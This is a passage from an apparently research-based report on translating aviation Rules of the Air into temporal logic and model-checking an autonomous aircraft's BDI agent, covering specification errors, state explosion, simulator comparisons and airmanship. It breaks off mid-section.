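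### When two rules conflict

Suppose the aircraft is near an aerodrome and needs to change heading when another aircraft appears straight ahead. The head-on rule requires a right turn, but the aerodrome rule forbids one. A pilot would turn right, since avoiding a collision matters more than keeping to the usual direction of turn. The rulebook supports this choice, because it makes the commander responsible for taking all possible measures to avoid a collision, even when flying with clearance.

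The SPIN version of the aerodrome rule includes this priority:

□((changeHeading ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise) → ¬(direction = Right))

The extra condition, ¬objectIsApproaching, suspends the aerodrome rule while something is approaching. The Executive's version lacks it. If the Executive ever believed that an object was approaching, that it should change heading and that it was near an aerodrome, with nobody having told it otherwise, the head-on formula would require it to believe that its direction was right and the aerodrome formula would forbid it. No agent can do both, so the two formulas together imply a third:

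□¬(B objectIsApproaching ∧ B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise)

An agent that passes both tests never gets into this situation, at least according to its recorded beliefs. Webster and colleagues report that the Executive passed both. If they ran the formulas as printed, the checker showed that the conflict never arose among the agent's beliefs, although they chose these two rules because they might conflict. The printed plans suggest an explanation. When the two reports arrive together, the agent handles the approaching object and presumably does not record the need to change heading until later. Alternatively, somebody may have accidentally dropped the exception when preparing the paper.

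The SPIN version is the better example for an assessor to follow, because a reviewer can see which rule takes priority and disagree with that choice. But adding priorities takes much more work as the number of rules grows. Three rules make three pairs that might conflict, and sixty make 1,770. Software can look for formulas that no agent could satisfy together, but a simple search would have missed this conflict, because an agent that never met another aircraft near an aerodrome would satisfy both formulas. The analyst has to include such an encounter in the search. The current rules also let a pilot depart from them when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety", so strictly speaking every formula needs at least one more exception.

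### Formulas that are too weak or too strong

By 2014 Webster and colleagues had formulas for seven requirements from the written rules. Three of these concern collisions. Besides turning right when head-on, the commander must take "all possible measures" to avoid hitting another aircraft, and must not fly so close to one as to create a danger of collision. The group used the same formula for all three:

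□(B intruderAircraft → ◇ B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

The formula requires that whenever the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes it has entered its emergency avoidance phase. This is weaker than the 2011 formula, which at least mentioned the right-hand direction. Because there is no deadline, an agent would comply even if it entered the phase after the other aircraft had passed. It could also comply while turning left, which would break the head-on rule but not necessarily the other two. The formula is the same for all three requirements, so it cannot capture that difference.

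The group defends the translation on the grounds that the Planner will calculate a route that steers the aircraft to the right, and that the Executive can respond to a collision risk only by entering the avoidance phase. This fairly describes how the software divides the work, but if "all possible measures" means only the measures the agent has been given, an agent with fewer options complies more easily. A human candidate who had learnt only one manoeuvre could not pass. The translation also loses the purpose of the requirement not to create a danger of collision, which is to avoid dangerous situations in the first place. An agent that repeatedly flew into other aircraft's paths and then dodged them would satisfy the formula.

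A similar problem affects the rule on flying over towns, which sets a minimum height of 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle nearby. If a sensor warns that the aircraft is too low, the agent must eventually enter the same avoidance phase it uses for other aircraft. The Planner then determines whether the aircraft climbs.

The weather rule has the opposite fault. It forbids an aircraft to set off for certain aerodromes if it can't contact them by radio and the forecast for its arrival is poor, meaning visibility under 10 kilometres or cloud below 1,500 feet. With all those conditions abbreviated to *badArrival*, the group's formula is:

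□((B waitingAtRamp ∧ B badArrival) → □ B waitingAtRamp)

The second □ requires the aircraft to stay at the ramp forever. If fog is forecast at eight o'clock, the forecast improves at nine and the aircraft leaves at ten, it violates the formula even though it has obeyed the rule. Webster and colleagues state that the aircraft will never taxi, take off or fly, and consider this an adequate translation. The Executive passed, presumably because it never reconsiders, or because the environment model never follows a bad forecast with a better one.

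The repair is small. Temporal logic has another operator, ○, which means "at the next step":

□((B waitingAtRamp ∧ B badArrival) → ○ B waitingAtRamp)

This holds the aircraft at the ramp for one more step each time the agent finds that conditions are still bad, and releases it when they improve.

### Vague words, distances and deadlines

Some rules are hard to translate because their wording is vague. After landing, for example, an aircraft must clear the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so". ◇ is too weak for this as well. Webster and colleagues suggest using ○ to forbid the agent to delay, or using a real-time model checker, which can test whether something happens within, say, five seconds. But ○ counts steps of the program, so an agent running on a slow computer could comply while the aircraft blocked the runway. A limit in seconds avoids that problem, but the rule doesn't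 give one, so the analyst has to choose it, and five seconds might be generous for a small drone but impossible for an airliner.

Some existing logics can express deadlines and distances. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic, which attach time limits to □ and ◇ and can handle continuously changing quantities. In such a logic, an assessor could write the head-on rule as □(B intruderAircraft → ◇[0,5] B direction(right)), which gives the agent five seconds to turn right. The formula □[0,∞) dist(vehicle, obstacle) ≥ d requires the vehicle to stay at least a distance d from an obstacle at all times. Such formulas need an environment model with real times and distances, like the one the Liverpool group built to check the rule about staying 500 feet away from people and structures. The formulas are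 also harder to verify, and for many realistic systems no fully automatic method exists.

Rules about position may need another kind of logic. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) uses ordinary temporal logic for the timing in the UK Highway Code's junction rules and adds a spatial logic for the vehicles' positions. "Head-on, or approximately so" is also a spatial condition, and somebody has to choose the angle beyond which it no longer applies.

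Even with a logic that includes numbers, the analyst must decide what "danger of collision" means. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a German overtaking rule under which no following road user may be "endangered". The researchers who formalised the rule first had to define that word precisely, a step they called concretisation. The Liverpool group's simulation used a placeholder sensor that reported any aircraft within 20,000 feet, whether or not it was on a collision course. This was adequate for a scenario with one other aircraft approaching head-on, but on a busy airport approach it would make the agent avoid aircraft that posed no threat.

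A poor substitute for a rule's wording can lose the rule's meaning. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) describes a program that checks compliance with a model-aircraft safety code before flight. It treats a flyer as "careless or reckless" if they have a history of violations. There may be little other evidence before take-off, but this test passes a reckless beginner with no violations and fails a careful flyer with one old offence.

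Even a well-considered definition involves a policy choice. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, replaced the "reasonable care" that drivers owe each other with five rules and a mathematical definition of safe distance. Critics replied that the rules are designed to keep the car from being at fault in an accident, which is different from avoiding accidents. A regulator should probably make this sort of choice, and should at least know when an analyst has made it.

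### Sixty rules, and translation by language model

Three rules, or even seven, are a small part of the rulebook. Webster and colleagues report that D. Liu wrote sixty Rules of the Air in temporal logic for a 2012 master's thesis at Liverpool, and they take this as a further sign that the logic suits the task. The thesis shows that analysts can write much more of the rulebook as formulas than the group had tried. It is weaker evidence that the formulas are right, because Liu concentrated on writing them and did not go on to verify an aircraft with them. A well-formed formula can still be wrong, for example if it never allows an aircraft to take off. A decade later, Sogokon and colleagues still thought it impractical to formalise the whole rulebook.

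Researchers have put much more effort into checking formulas than into studying how to write them. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers, of which 130 used model checking and only six dealt with formal specification alone. The count somewhat understates the work on specification, because everyone who runs a model checker has to write some properties first.

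Language models could make the drafting much faster. Older translation programs mostly parsed restricted forms of English or matched sentences to set patterns. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) describes large language models as now the most common approach. The measured results most relevant to the Rules of the Air come from road traffic. According to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a system called TR2MTL used GPT-4 to translate German and international traffic rules into metric temporal logic, with an accuracy of about 73 per cent.

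Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules that German courts had inferred from a single road marking, the solid white line. The target was Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and the researchers kept the courts' ambiguous phrasing. They compared three methods:

| Method | Rules translated correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 |
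| Semi-controlled English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 |
| Ordinary English, with instructions to work in four stages and no examples | 15 of 20 |

In the four-stage method, the model first identifies who must or must not do what, and under which conditions. Second, it describes the road scene implied by the rule, such as two lanes with traffic in opposite directions. Third, it writes the logic, and finally it sets out all its work with a short explanation. This method did best, but its lead of three rules out of twenty could easily be luck. With so few rules, its true accuracy could be from about 53 to 89 per cent.

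GPT-4.1 was already an old model when this paper came out, and newer ones would probably do better. But they would have to do much better before an assessor could skip checking their translations. If each translation has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all sixty in a set like Liu's are right is only about 55 per cent. At 75 per cent each, it is about three in a hundred million. A better model also can't settle what the drafters left open. If the law doesn't fix how close is dangerous, picking a distance is a policy choice whether a model or a human analyst does it, and the model's output may be less likely to disclose that choice.

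### Checking the examiner's questions

This supports a serious objection to the Liverpool proposal. The model checker checks whether the agent satisfies the formulas, but nobody has verified that the formulas match the law, and no program can do so because the law is written in English. A regulator could therefore receive a valid proof that the aircraft obeys a formula that misstates the law.

Human examiners have a similar problem. Sogokon and colleagues note that a driving examiner applies a personal interpretation of the Highway Code, which nobody has verified either. However, an examiner who sees a driver obey the letter of a rule and do something absurd can reconsider that interpretation, while a formula stays fixed during a check. A mistake in the formula also affects every aircraft that runs the program. But other people can read a formula before it is used, whereas an examiner's interpretation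 is mostly unwritten.

Pilots and aviation lawyers know what the rules mean, but few of them can review the formulas because few read temporal logic. The formulas also soon become unwieldy. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors, which takes a notoriously long formula to express. NASA's requirements tool FRET makes review easier. Its users write requirements in a restricted form of English with exact meanings, and the tool translates them into logic, so a pilot can review the English instead of the symbols. The pilot must still catch poorly chosen words, such as "eventually" in a requirement to avoid a collision, where it is too weak.

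Webster and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the translations were accurate, and propose requirements engineering, the systematic study of what a system has to do. They mention KAOS, a method that starts from goals and works out what each component must do to achieve them. It would probably have helped with the three collision requirements, because an analyst would have had to assign the right turn to a component. That component would have been the Planner, so it would have been obvious that checking the Executive alone could not establish that the aircraft would turn right.

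The most direct way to catch a mistranslated rule is to test its formula on scenarios. Experts describe short flights and label each one legal or illegal, preferably before they see the formula, and software then checks whether the formula labels them the same way. A flight that leaves after the fog has lifted would have exposed the error in the weather formula, and a flight that dodges to the left would have exposed the error in the collision formula. Scenarios can't prove a translation correct, since they cover only what the experts think of, but each rule is short enough for a few well-chosen flights to test most of its wording.

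Two teams could also translate the same rule separately and use software to search for a flight on which their formulas disagree. For the two versions of the aerodrome rule, it would find a flight in which an aircraft turns right near an aerodrome to avoid another aircraft. A language model would be useful as a cheap second team, even at 75 per cent accuracy, because its mistakes would mostly show up as disagreements. The experts would then judge a particular flight, which is much easier for a pilot than judging a formula.

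## Running the model checker and reading its result

Once the rules are written in logic, the assessor can run the model checker. The Liverpool group's checks took milliseconds on a simplified model of the aircraft's control system and minutes or hours on the Executive itself. One of the longer checks found an error that had not shown up in simulated flights. But a pass shows only that the agent acts properly on its beliefs, and those beliefs may be wrong.

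### A small model checked by SPIN

In 2011 Webster and colleagues wrote the simplified model in PROMELA, a language for describing processes that send each other messages. After talking to researchers at BAE Systems, they assumed an agent made of simple rules, such as turning right if an aircraft is approaching head-on. The model's four processes are the Executive, a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control.

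The Executive tracks its direction and the stage of the mission, such as waiting at the ramp or taking off. If the sensor unit reports an object approaching head-on, the Executive switches to emergency avoidance and sets its direction to the right. When the sensor unit reports that the object has passed, the Executive resumes what it was doing before.

In the model, the sensor unit raises alerts arbitrarily, the navigation manager requests heading changes arbitrarily, and air traffic control may grant or refuse clearance. These arbitrary choices take the place of a simulated airspace and create the branches the checker has to explore. They also make the check more general, because an alert can come at awkward moments that a designer might not think to test.

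SPIN, the standard checker for PROMELA, searches for a run that breaks the rule. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the method. The checker negates the formula, builds a small machine that recognises offending runs, and runs it in step with the model. One bad state is enough to break a rule about what must always be true. A formula with ◇ is harder to refute, since an aircraft that hasn't landed yet might still land later, so the checker looks for a loop. If the model can return to an earlier state without the aircraft having landed, it can repeat the loop forever, and ◇ landed is false.

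The model passed all three rules.

### The Executive checked by Agent Java PathFinder

For the second set-up, the group wrote the Executive's 44 plans in Gwendolen and moved the sensor unit, the navigation manager and air traffic control into a Java environment model. A Java interpreter carries out the plans. Agent Java PathFinder (Agent JPF) runs the interpreter on a modified Java virtual machine, which can save its state and return to it to try another branch.

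The checker therefore executes the agent's real program, which is slow. In one check from the 2014 paper, it executed about 1.7 billion Java instructions to explore 365 states, or more than four million per state. A PROMELA model omits nearly all of that work.

In return, the assessor doesn't have to rely on a separate description of the agent. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that the check doesn't slow the agent down in the air, because it happens before the flight. A manufacturer loses the first advantage if its agent is already written in another language. Webster and colleagues give the example of SPARK Ada, a language for high-integrity software, and warn that a Gwendolen or PROMELA copy of such an agent may be inaccurate.

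### Why the number of runs explodes

Suppose each of the four processes in the PROMELA model takes five steps, and steps from different processes can happen in any order. The number of possible orders is 20!/(5!)⁴, or about 11.7 billion.

The checker doesn't have to follow them all, because many lead to the same state. If all that matters about a process is how many of its five steps it has completed, each process has six possible positions and the four together have only 6⁴, or 1,296, states. A checker that records the states it has visited can abandon a branch as soon as it reaches one of them again. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes how Java PathFinder uses this technique, known as state matching.

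State matching helps much less when the number of distinct states grows. A fifth process with six positions would multiply that number by six, and a fuel gauge that reads whole litres from 0 to 200 would multiply it by 201. The usual remedy is to leave out detail. Webster and colleagues cite 1994 work in which Clarke, Grumberg and Long checked a program with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ states by replacing it with a simplified version. The Liverpool group left the agent's program unchanged and simplified only its surroundings.

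They also designed the Executive to have fewer branches. By 2014 it had seven subsystems, including the fuel sensor, the Planner and the collision sensor, and it polled them in turn instead of letting them send messages at any time. This kept the Executive from being overloaded with messages and reduced the number of states. Many of its plans also lock several deeds together so the agent carries them out as a single step.

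Agent JPF also explores the whole state space again for every property, according to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024). If each of the 23 properties in the 2014 paper took two hours, checking them one after another would take nearly two days, and a cautious assessor would repeat all the checks after any change to the agent's plans.

### A planted error and a real one

In 2011, Webster and colleagues put a typical programming mistake into the Executive to see whether the checker would catch it. When an object is approaching and the navigation manager requests a heading change at the same time, the correct program avoids the object first. The faulty program gave neither task priority. Near an aerodrome, it would start turning right to avoid the object, then turn left to get back on course.

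Agent JPF found the fault when the group checked the head-on rule. A tester who tried the two reports one at a time would have missed it, because it appears only when both arrive together. But this was a fairly easy test for the checker. Two reports with two possible values each make only four combinations, and the researchers already knew which combination was broken and had a formula that covered it.

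The other error was a real one. By 2014 the group had flown the Executive in a flight simulator before checking it against the formulas. Most of the properties held, but some did not, including this one:

□(B fuel(level, L, N) → ◇ ¬B fuel(level, L, N))

Here L is the amount of fuel and N is the number of the reading. The formula requires that whenever the agent believes a fuel reading, it eventually stops believing it. This is necessary because the Executive stores each new reading as a separate belief and has to delete the old one. If it doesn't, it may believe it has two different amounts of fuel and approve a route using the wrong one.

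The checker's reports for the faulty program and the corrected one show what a fail and a pass look like:

| | Faulty program | Corrected program |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Property violated | No errors detected |
| Time | 5 min 41 s | 1 h 58 min 46 s |
| New states explored | 28 | 365 |
| Returns to a state already explored | 1 | 261 |
| Times the checker backtracked | 0 | 625 |

The corrected program took about 21 times as long to check because the checker can stop at the first violation but must explore every branch to confirm a pass.

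To find the cause, the researchers ran the check again in a slower mode that prints the agent's beliefs at every stage. At the point of failure, the aircraft was parked at Sumburgh after its flight, and the agent's beliefs still included a fuel reading of 200 litres. They first checked the plans for approach and landing, where the agent last checks its fuel, but those deleted the reading correctly. The agent received readings at three points in the mission but deleted them at only two, missing the one at the start, when it was planning to taxi. The researchers added the missing deletion to one plan, and the program passed less than 24 hours after the failure.

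The simulated flights had missed the error because the aircraft always had enough fuel. The agent presumably had the old reading in memory on those flights too, but either reading would have led to the same decision. The error would have mattered if the aircraft had arrived near Sumburgh with too little fuel to approach and land, and the agent had relied on the earlier, higher reading.

The checker found the error on the first run it tried, without backtracking, so finding it did not require an exhaustive search. Anyone who had inspected the agent's beliefs at the end of one ordinary simulated flight could have found it. Having a formula about the agent's memory helped because it made somebody look there.

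That formula doesn't come from the Rules of the Air, and no examiner would think to test a human pilot on it. An assessor who tested only the pilot's syllabus would have missed the error, so software also needs its own exam. Even this formula doesn't fully cover the hazard, because ◇ sets no deadline. An agent could keep and use an old reading for an hour after a new one arrived and still pass. A formula forbidding two fuel levels at once would test for the danger directly.

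### Checking the 500-foot rule

The environment models described so far contain no distances, so they can't show whether the aircraft stays 500 feet from other aircraft. In *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues built a more detailed model to check this rule by copying a manoeuvre from their flight simulator.

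The unmanned aircraft is flying straight and level when another aircraft approaches head-on and never changes course. A sensor detects it at 20,000 feet. The Executive enters its avoidance phase, and the unmanned aircraft turns right by 10.6 degrees. Once the other aircraft is out of range, the unmanned aircraft turns left to resume its route. The environment model tracks speed, heading, latitude and longitude, but keeps both aircraft at a constant altitude. The researchers also cut this version of the Executive from 23 plans to those needed for the manoeuvre.

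Webster and colleagues checked the formula □¬B separationUnsafe, which means that the agent never believes separation is unsafe. The environment model gives the agent that belief whenever the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart. With the sensor range fixed, the checker had only one run to examine. They concede that this looks like ordinary testing, but reply that the checker tests the property at every step and can print the steps leading to a failure. This isn't much of an advantage, since a simulator could also measure the distance at every step and stop when it fell below 500 feet.

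The group then had the checker vary the sensor's range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres, or about 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre. That makes 1,001 runs, and the aircraft kept its distance in all of them. However, when the researchers compared the environment model with the flight simulator, the distances did not match:

| Where the group measured it | Sensor range | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
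| Environment model, instant turns | 16,700 feet | 944 feet |
| Environment model, instant turns | 20,000 feet | 1,129 feet |
| Environment model, gradual turns | 20,000 feet | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 20,000 feet | 820 feet |

In the first environment model, the aircraft changed heading instantly, while in the simulator it turned at 0.83 degrees a second. After the group added this turn rate to the model, its difference from the simulator fell from 309 feet to 109 feet. They suggest that the remaining difference may come from the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn. When they repeated the check, the aircraft passed at every range.

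Both environment models put the aircraft further apart than the simulator did, which is an unsafe error. A rough calculation shows when this would matter. In the first model, the closest approach is about 5.65 per cent of the sensor range, so the aircraft would obey the rule with a range as short as 8,900 feet. The simulated aircraft comes 309 feet closer, mainly because turning takes time. That difference should be about the same at any sensor range, so the simulated aircraft would break the rule at ranges below about 14,300 feet. Between those two ranges, the checker would have passed an aircraft that flew too close to another in the simulator.

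All the ranges the group tested were above 14,300 feet, so the result probably stands. Even at the shortest range, subtracting the 309 feet leaves about 635 feet. But they chose that range because it was roughly 1,000 metres below the maximum, not because it was the worst a degraded sensor would do. An assessor should ask how short the sensor's range can get in haze or rain, and test down to that distance.

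### Why more detail can cover fewer cases

Webster and colleagues explain that a more detailed environment model can make for a weaker test. Suppose a collision sensor sends only one signal, which indicates whether another aircraft is approaching head-on. The checker can try both values and so cover every input the sensor could give the agent. If an analyst replaces the signal with a detailed simulation of air traffic in which no aircraft comes head-on, the sensor never raises an alert, and the checker never examines how the agent responds to one.

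The 500-foot check was similarly limited, because it covered one aircraft on one path and varied only the sensor's range. An analyst could vary the rest as well, but combining 1,001 sensor ranges with just 50 speeds and 36 directions of approach would require about 1.8 million runs, which would take three weeks at one second each. The group recommends using several environment models at different levels of detail, so that a simple one covers every signal and a detailed one covers the distances.

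Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, prefer to start by working out what information can reach the agent and letting the checker try every combination, however unlikely. If the agent passes, it behaves properly whatever its sensors report. But it may fail the check because of something that could never happen, such as a fuel gauge jumping from empty to full in mid-flight. The analyst can then rule the event out with a stated assumption, which a regulator can read and challenge.

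Dennis and colleagues argue that the assumptions in a detailed model are harder to find and may not be clear even to the people who built it. For example, the group noticed how much the instant turns mattered only after comparing the results with the simulator.

Even a crude model of the world can be good at finding faults. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs a robot had shown in field tests. This suggests that an assessor can trust a simple model more when it reveals a fault than when it shows that the aircraft keeps a certain distance.

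### What a pass means

Dennis and colleagues consider it crucial to verify that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They replace the requirement □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, with □B ¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. They state that the guarantee covers the system's decisions, not their effects on the world. To conclude that the aircraft is safe, an assessor also needs evidence about the sensors, the Planner and the flight controls, and an environment model that leaves out nothing important.

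The position of the "not" also matters. An agent satisfies □B ¬bad only if it always believes that things are all right. The 500-foot check used □¬B bad, which requires only that the agent never believe things are bad, so an agent with no beliefs at all would satisfy it. This was harmless in the check because the environment model always gave the agent this information when another aircraft was too close. On a real aircraft with a dead sensor, the agent would still satisfy the formula even if it was about to collide with another aircraft.

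An agent can satisfy a verified property about its beliefs even when those beliefs are false. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a Gwendolen agent on a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The agent's only plan is to send a stop command when it believes an obstacle is too close (within 5 centimetres), and then record the belief that it has stopped. Agent JPF verified □(B tooClose → ◇ B stopped). But the agent records "stopped" because it has sent the command, without checking the wheels. If the brakes failed, the robot would hit the obstacle and still satisfy the formula.

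The check may also have been easier to pass than it looks. In the code as printed, the environment model sometimes sends the agent a report that it has stopped, but never one that an obstacle is too close. Unless another part of the program supplies that report, the condition before the formula's arrow never occurs, and the formula holds vacuously, whatever the agent does. An assessor can guard against this by first using the checker to confirm that the condition can occur.

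Besides using the formula, Benjumea and colleagues drove the robot in simulation and in a laboratory, where they moved cones and barrels into its path. In the laboratory, it stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. These tests are better evidence than the formula that the robot stops, although they cover far fewer situations than a model checker could.

### The objection that pilots also have to see

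One objection to the Liverpool proposal is that it examines how well an aircraft decides what to do but not how well it notices things, and deciding may be the easier skill. A human candidate who avoided every aircraft they saw but failed to see half of them would not get a licence, yet an aircraft with the same fault could pass every check described here.

Engineers can test the parts of the system outside the agent by other means. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) shows how this might work for a Mars rover. The researchers checked the agent with Agent JPF, the interface between the agent and its environment with a program verifier called Dafny, and the software that carries out the agent's actions with a third tool. Benjumea and colleagues similarly used Dafny to prove that a stop command overrides the robot's normal navigation.

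This reply seems good as far as it goes. Human licensing also divides the work, since a doctor tests the pilot's eyesight and a written exam tests the rules, and nobody expects the exam to cover eyesight. But a pilot then has to use everything at once in front of an examiner. Somebody has to test the assembled aircraft too, because its parts can all pass separate tests and still be incompatible. For example, the sensor might report only aircraft within 10,000 feet when the Planner is designed to receive a warning at 20,000.

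Dividing the work is also harder when perception and judgment overlap. A pilot who isn't sure whether a speck is an aircraft can look again or turn slightly as a precaution. The Executive either receives an alert or doesn't, so any doubt has to be settled inside the sensor, where the model checker can't examine it. A better agent could hold beliefs about how reliable a report is, and an analyst could then check what the agent does when the report is doubtful.

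Webster and colleagues note that model checking can also cover inaccurate sensors, though they mostly leave this aside. No agent can avoid an aircraft it has no information about, so a formula about actual collisions would fail. But an analyst could still check that the agent responds sensibly when two sensors disagree or one stops sending data. Luckcuck adds that checks before flight assume correct sensors, so developers should consider also checking the system while it runs.

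### An exhaustive check and a test flight

A model checker is most useful for faults that depend on rare combinations of events. Suppose an agent makes a mistake for only one combination of twenty yes-or-no reports. There are 1,048,576 combinations, so a thousand test flights with random combinations would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including the one that triggers the mistake. An examiner on a single flight has almost no chance of seeing it. The checker will find the mistake if it has enough time and memory and the analyst has written a formula that the mistake violates.

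A test flight, by contrast, covers very few situations, but they are real and include things no analyst put in the model. A gust may push the aircraft off its heading, or low sun may blind the camera. An examiner may also notice that something looks wrong without having a formula for it.

Once an agent has passed a thorough model check, test flights are probably most useful for examining the assumptions behind the check. The test team could measure how quickly the aircraft turns, how far away the sensor detects a small aeroplane, and how often the sensor gives false alarms. If any measurement differs from the environment model, the analyst can correct the model and run the check again, as the Liverpool group did with its simulator.

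### Tools and scale in 2025 and 2026

Agent JPF was still the checker for Gwendolen programs in 2026, but the published examples haven't steadily grown in size. The nuclear robot of 2025 has one plan and one property, compared with the Executive's 44 plans in 2011. The robot's makers wanted to show that a small, verified agent could supervise a complicated robot, so the tool may be able to handle larger agents. But nobody has yet used it to show that the method works for an agent able to fly a real commercial route.

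The tool also restricts which rules an assessor can test. Benjumea and colleagues report that Agent JPF can't handle probabilities, explicit deadlines or ○, the operator for "at the next step". They wanted their robot to stop immediately, but could only verify that it would eventually believe it had stopped. The lack of ○ also rules out the repaired weather formula from the previous section as written, although the language does have R, for "releases", which can do the same job:

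□((B waitingAtRamp ∧ B badArrival) → (¬B badArrival R B waitingAtRamp))

This keeps the aircraft at the ramp until the agent no longer believes conditions on arrival will be bad. The assessor would need a different checker for deadlines and probabilities, and probably a separate model of the agent to run it on.

Azaiez and colleagues found that 31 of the 181 papers they surveyed (17 per cent) used more than one formal method, up from 13 per cent in a survey published in 2019. They suggest that state explosion may be one reason researchers combine methods, because proof methods that don't explore states one by one can cover cases that a model checker can't.

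Language models may help with checking large programs. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents work out what each part of a program should do and plan how to check it, and a conventional checker then carries out the plan. The system found confirmed defects in heavily tested software, and it scales from single functions to large programs without hand-written specifications.

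This is a much larger scale than the Liverpool group attempted, but it gives a different kind of assurance. The checker is bounded, so it examines runs only up to a set length and could miss a fault that appears after hours of flight. A specification that an AI agent infers for a program also may not match the Rules of the Air. The method looks more promising for the software that the Liverpool group took for granted, such as the Planner and the flight control system, where a software crash or memory error is a defect whatever the law requires.

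Other researchers have begun to model-check agents built around language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes an approach that treats the language model as a source of unpredictable choices, much as the PROMELA model treated the sensor unit in 2011. The checker can then examine whether the surrounding program stays safe whatever the language model outputs, but somebody must first write the formal model.

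## Judging airmanship as well as rule compliance

Airmanship includes things a good pilot does that the Rules of the Air don't require, such as checking the fuel before setting off. It also includes breaking one of those rules when obeying it would be dangerous. The Liverpool group tried to check its agents for both. The extra duties were fairly easy to write in logic, although most of the formulas are much weaker than the duties they represent. Deciding when to break a rule is harder to examine, because nobody can list all the situations that call for it.

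### What aviators mean by airmanship

ICAO defines airmanship as the consistent use of "good judgement and well-developed knowledge, skills and attitudes" to accomplish flight objectives. The FAA's handbook for aeroplane pilots similarly combines an understanding of flight, precise handling and sound judgment. An examiner can learn roughly what to look for from these definitions, but an analyst couldn't turn either into a formula because they don't specify which judgments are good.

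In *Redefining Airmanship* (1997), former US Air Force pilot Tony Kern presents a model of airmanship that starts with discipline, skill and proficiency. It then adds knowledge of oneself, the aircraft, the team, the environment and the risks, and puts situational awareness and judgment at the top. Kern wants "uncompromising flight discipline", so pilots who casually break rules have poor airmanship, even if they fly brilliantly. By this standard, an agent shouldn't get credit just for being willing to depart from the rules.

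Remote drone pilots have adopted the idea too. *UASPC condensed v1.0*, a code of recommended practices, encourages them to see themselves as aviators and is meant to promote airmanship and good judgment.

Webster and colleagues call airmanship "somewhat nebulous" and give it a working definition of behaviour that people would expect from a competent pilot but that the rules may not mention. Their examples are checking the aircraft's systems before take-off and diverting when new weather information arrives. They add that the safest course may sometimes be to ignore a rule or deliberately break it.

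### When the law lets a pilot break a rule

Aviation law allows pilots to deviate from its rules in some emergencies. Under the US regulation 14 CFR 91.3(b), a pilot in command who faces an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action "may deviate from any rule of this part to the extent required" to meet it. The international and European rules have a similar exception for deviations absolutely necessary for safety. An agent that deviates from a rule is therefore not necessarily acting illegally. It might even break the law by refusing to deviate, since the commander must also take all possible measures to avoid a collision.

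The permission is narrow, however. The US version applies only in an emergency that needs immediate action, and the pilot may deviate from the rules only as far as the emergency requires. The FAA can then ask for a written report of the deviation.

A BDI agent is well suited to the last requirement because it can store its reasons. Fisher and colleagues point out that a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit in memory differs from one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. The two look the same from outside, but an assessor who can read the agent's beliefs can tell them apart. The assessor can also check a formula such as □(departing → B emergency), which requires that the agent depart from a rule only when it believes there is an emergency. The agent may still be wrong about the emergency, or depart further than it needs to.

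### An engine failure that the procedures did not foresee

Fisher and colleagues mention a flight on which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. The description fits Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that left Singapore on 4 November 2010. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, a turbine disc burst minutes after take-off and sent debris through the left wing, damaging fuel tanks and wiring. The aircraft's monitoring system then displayed a long series of faults, most with a procedure for the crew to follow.

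The crew spent about 50 minutes working through the messages but didn't follow them all. Some called for transferring fuel between tanks, which the crew decided not to do because they doubted that the fuel system was intact. They also tested how the damaged aircraft handled before they tried to land it. None of the 469 people on board was hurt.

An agent like the Executive could have a plan for each message, and each plan could pass its check. For example, □(B fuelImbalance → ◇ B transferringFuel) would hold for an agent that pumped good fuel into a leaking tank. The crew did better because they saw that one cause might explain many of the messages, and that the procedures assumed an aircraft with less damage. An analyst could add "unless the tank is leaking" to the formula, but only after thinking of the case where a leak and an imbalance occur together.

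The flight sets a demanding standard for software. Five pilots were in the cockpit, two more than the normal crew, because one captain was checking the crew and a senior captain was assessing that captain. Pilots don't have to show this level of airmanship to get a licence. But a regulator presumably hopes that licensed pilots will have some of it, and has no such reason for hope when the candidate is a program.

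### The left turn that breaks the rule

In 2011 Webster and colleagues gave the Executive one lawful departure of this sort. An aircraft is approaching head-on, so the rule requires a right turn. But the other aircraft's left wing drops, which suggests that it is about to turn left, toward the Executive's right. If the Executive turned right, both aircraft would move to the same side, so a sensible pilot would turn left.

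The researchers rewrote the sensor unit so that it reports what the other aircraft seems to intend as well as its approach, and gave the Executive new plans for these reports. The old formula demanded a right turn every time, so the improved agent would have failed it. They replaced it with three formulas, of which they print one:

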